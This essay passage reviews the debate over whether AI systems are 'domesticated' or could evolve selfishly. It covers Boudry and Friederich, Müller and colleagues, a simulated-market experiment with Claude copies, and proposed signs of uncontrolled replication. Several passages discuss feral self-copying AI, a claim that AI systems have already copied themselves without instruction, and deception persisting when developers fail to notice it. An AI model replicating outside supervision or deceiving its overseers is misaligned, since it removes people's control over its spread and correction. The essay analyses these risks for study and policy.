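He disagrees with those who expect AI to replace humanity. Bacteria did not vanish when eukaryotes appeared, and animals later gave them new places to live. This is a fair reading of the history of life, but it is less comforting than it sounds because the bacteria that became mitochondria survived only as parts of other cells.

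### Is AI domesticated?

The main critics of the evolutionary warnings accept that AI could become dangerous by evolving, but deny that it is close to doing so. Boudry and Friederich (2025) wrote *The Selfish Machine?* in response to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that competition between companies would make AI systems evolve to be selfish.

Boudry and Friederich point out that the conditions for natural selection also hold when people breed dogs. Dogs vary, they inherit their temperaments, and some leave more puppies than others. Yet breeders often produced meek and obedient animals, because they killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. So the three conditions alone don't determine whether selfishness will evolve. It also depends on who controls reproduction. OpenAI built GPT-5 and decided to release it, rather than GPT-4 making slightly different copies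 of itself that competed in the wild.

They call AI domesticated for this reason, though they don't mean it is safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill. An AI system would become feral if it copied itself without human supervision, and they agree with Hendrycks that competition among highly capable feral systems could be a grave danger.

Boudry and Friederich add that AI development is only weakly Darwinian, since engineers make large, deliberate changes and borrow features from rival systems. Müller and colleagues find the same facts alarming, because design and borrowing speed up evolution. Boudry and Friederich seem to be right that evolution guided by foresight need not favour selfishness. But if a self-improving AI system supplied the foresight, people would still have lost control of its reproduction, and the comparison with dog breeding would no longer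 be reassuring.

Even breeders can get traits they did not choose. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave twenty copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly different system prompts and set them the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. Every answer earned 100 units of currency. When a copy went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a prompt rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. Nobody told the copies about the payments or gave them any feedback.

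In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, so a copy had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Over the 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In another market wrong answers cost nothing, but each token a copy wrote cost one unit. Accuracy there fell from 37% to 10%, and the evolved prompts included lines such as "You are a silent calculator". In a control with no payments, where two random copies were replaced each round, accuracy drifted up to 67%. That rise was not statistically significant, but accuracy under token pricing clearly moved in the opposite direction.

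Selecting for short answers also produced wrong ones, because the model calculates better when it writes out its working. This supports Müller and colleagues' worry about traits that are linked to the ones breeders want. The experiment is still a breeder scenario, though, since the researchers wrote the rules and a program did the copying. A customer who checked the answers would have stopped buying them, so the result applies best to work that nobody checks.

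### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry's July 2026 commentary in PNAS condensed a longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which takes Müller and colleagues' arguments one at a time. They had objected that domestication assumes central control, whereas anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public. Boudry answers that domestication doesn't require central control, since no central authority designed the breeds of dog. He adds that many breeders with different demands make it less likely that all AI will evolve in one direction.

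He also denies that greater ability makes a system harder to control, and gives the example of chess programs, which have been far better than any human player for decades and have never resisted their users. This is a weak example, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while developers now build AI systems to write code and operate other software.

Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, but he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. However, he and Friederich had noted that most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating, so their history is better evidence about programs that spread than about programs that evolve.

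In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue mainly from precaution. They think regulators should act on the worst case, because experts disagree about the danger and the worst outcomes include the collapse of society. They also argue that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, and that tests may not reveal rare disasters. If a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses, a test of 10,000 uses will miss the failure about nine times in ten. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, although this did not result from evolution.

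Boudry responded in another essay, *What Does AI Want?*, that precaution can also do harm, as when fear of nuclear power led to many deaths from burning fossil fuels instead. He also points out that dog breeders judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genes. But a bad dog can harm only the people near it, whereas developers may run millions of copies of a flawed AI system at once.

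His better argument is that evolution favours deception only when it helps the deceiver reproduce. A moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more offspring because the false eyes deceive birds. A language model doesn't get copied more because it deceives a user, and if developers notice the deception, they retrain the model. So deception in today's models is not an evolved strategy. The argument would fail if deceptive systems began to spread because their users or developers didn't notice the deception.

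The two sides agree more on policy than on timing. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and Müller and colleagues want people to have complete central control over AI reproduction. Both accept that uncontrolled evolution has not yet begun.

### What would show that a transition had begun?

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it is measurable. They would check each AI system for five properties: whether it can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or tools persist in those instances, whether these can change, whether something selects among the variants, and whether the system can act on the outside world. They would also require developers to record the descent of prompts, memories, adapters and merged models. Their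 thresholds are mostly prohibitions, such as a ban on unsupervised self-deployment, and Rana and Singh give no figure for how much evolvability is too much.

The earliest sign of a transition would be AI systems that copy themselves without being told to, and whose copies do the same. A single escape would not be enough, because the copies would die out unless each left more than one successor on average. If each left an average of 1.1, their number would grow tenfold about every 24 generations.

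The copies would also have to differ in heritable ways that affect how many successors they leave. Records of descent could show this only when compared with a baseline, because some lineages die out by chance. In the simulated markets, an average of 6.7 of the 20 founding lineages survived 25 rounds of random replacement. Under token pricing, with about the same number of replacements, only 1.3 survived, which indicates selection.

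To tell whether AI systems are evolving by natural selection or through human choices, investigators could look for traits that spread despite people's efforts to remove them. If a clean-up tool deleted a smaller share of an AI system's copies each time it ran, that would be strong evidence of natural selection, especially if the surviving copies descended from earlier survivors. If a trait spread because customers liked it, people would still be doing the selecting.

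None of these signs would establish a transition in individuality. That would require parts that once spread separately to spread only together. For AI systems, this would mean that prompts, memories and parameters stopped appearing in new combinations, and that a system that lost one of them left no successors. For people, it would mean that those without an inherited AI system could rarely, if ever, raise children, and that the number of descendants depended on the particular pairing of family and AI.

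Evidence from families would take many generations to collect, so a change would probably be visible in businesses first. Researchers could check whether new businesses resembled the ones their AI came from more than they resembled other businesses, and whether that resemblance affected which of them produced successors. They would have to compare businesses that used the same AI supplier, because a supplier's customers may look alike even if none descends from another.
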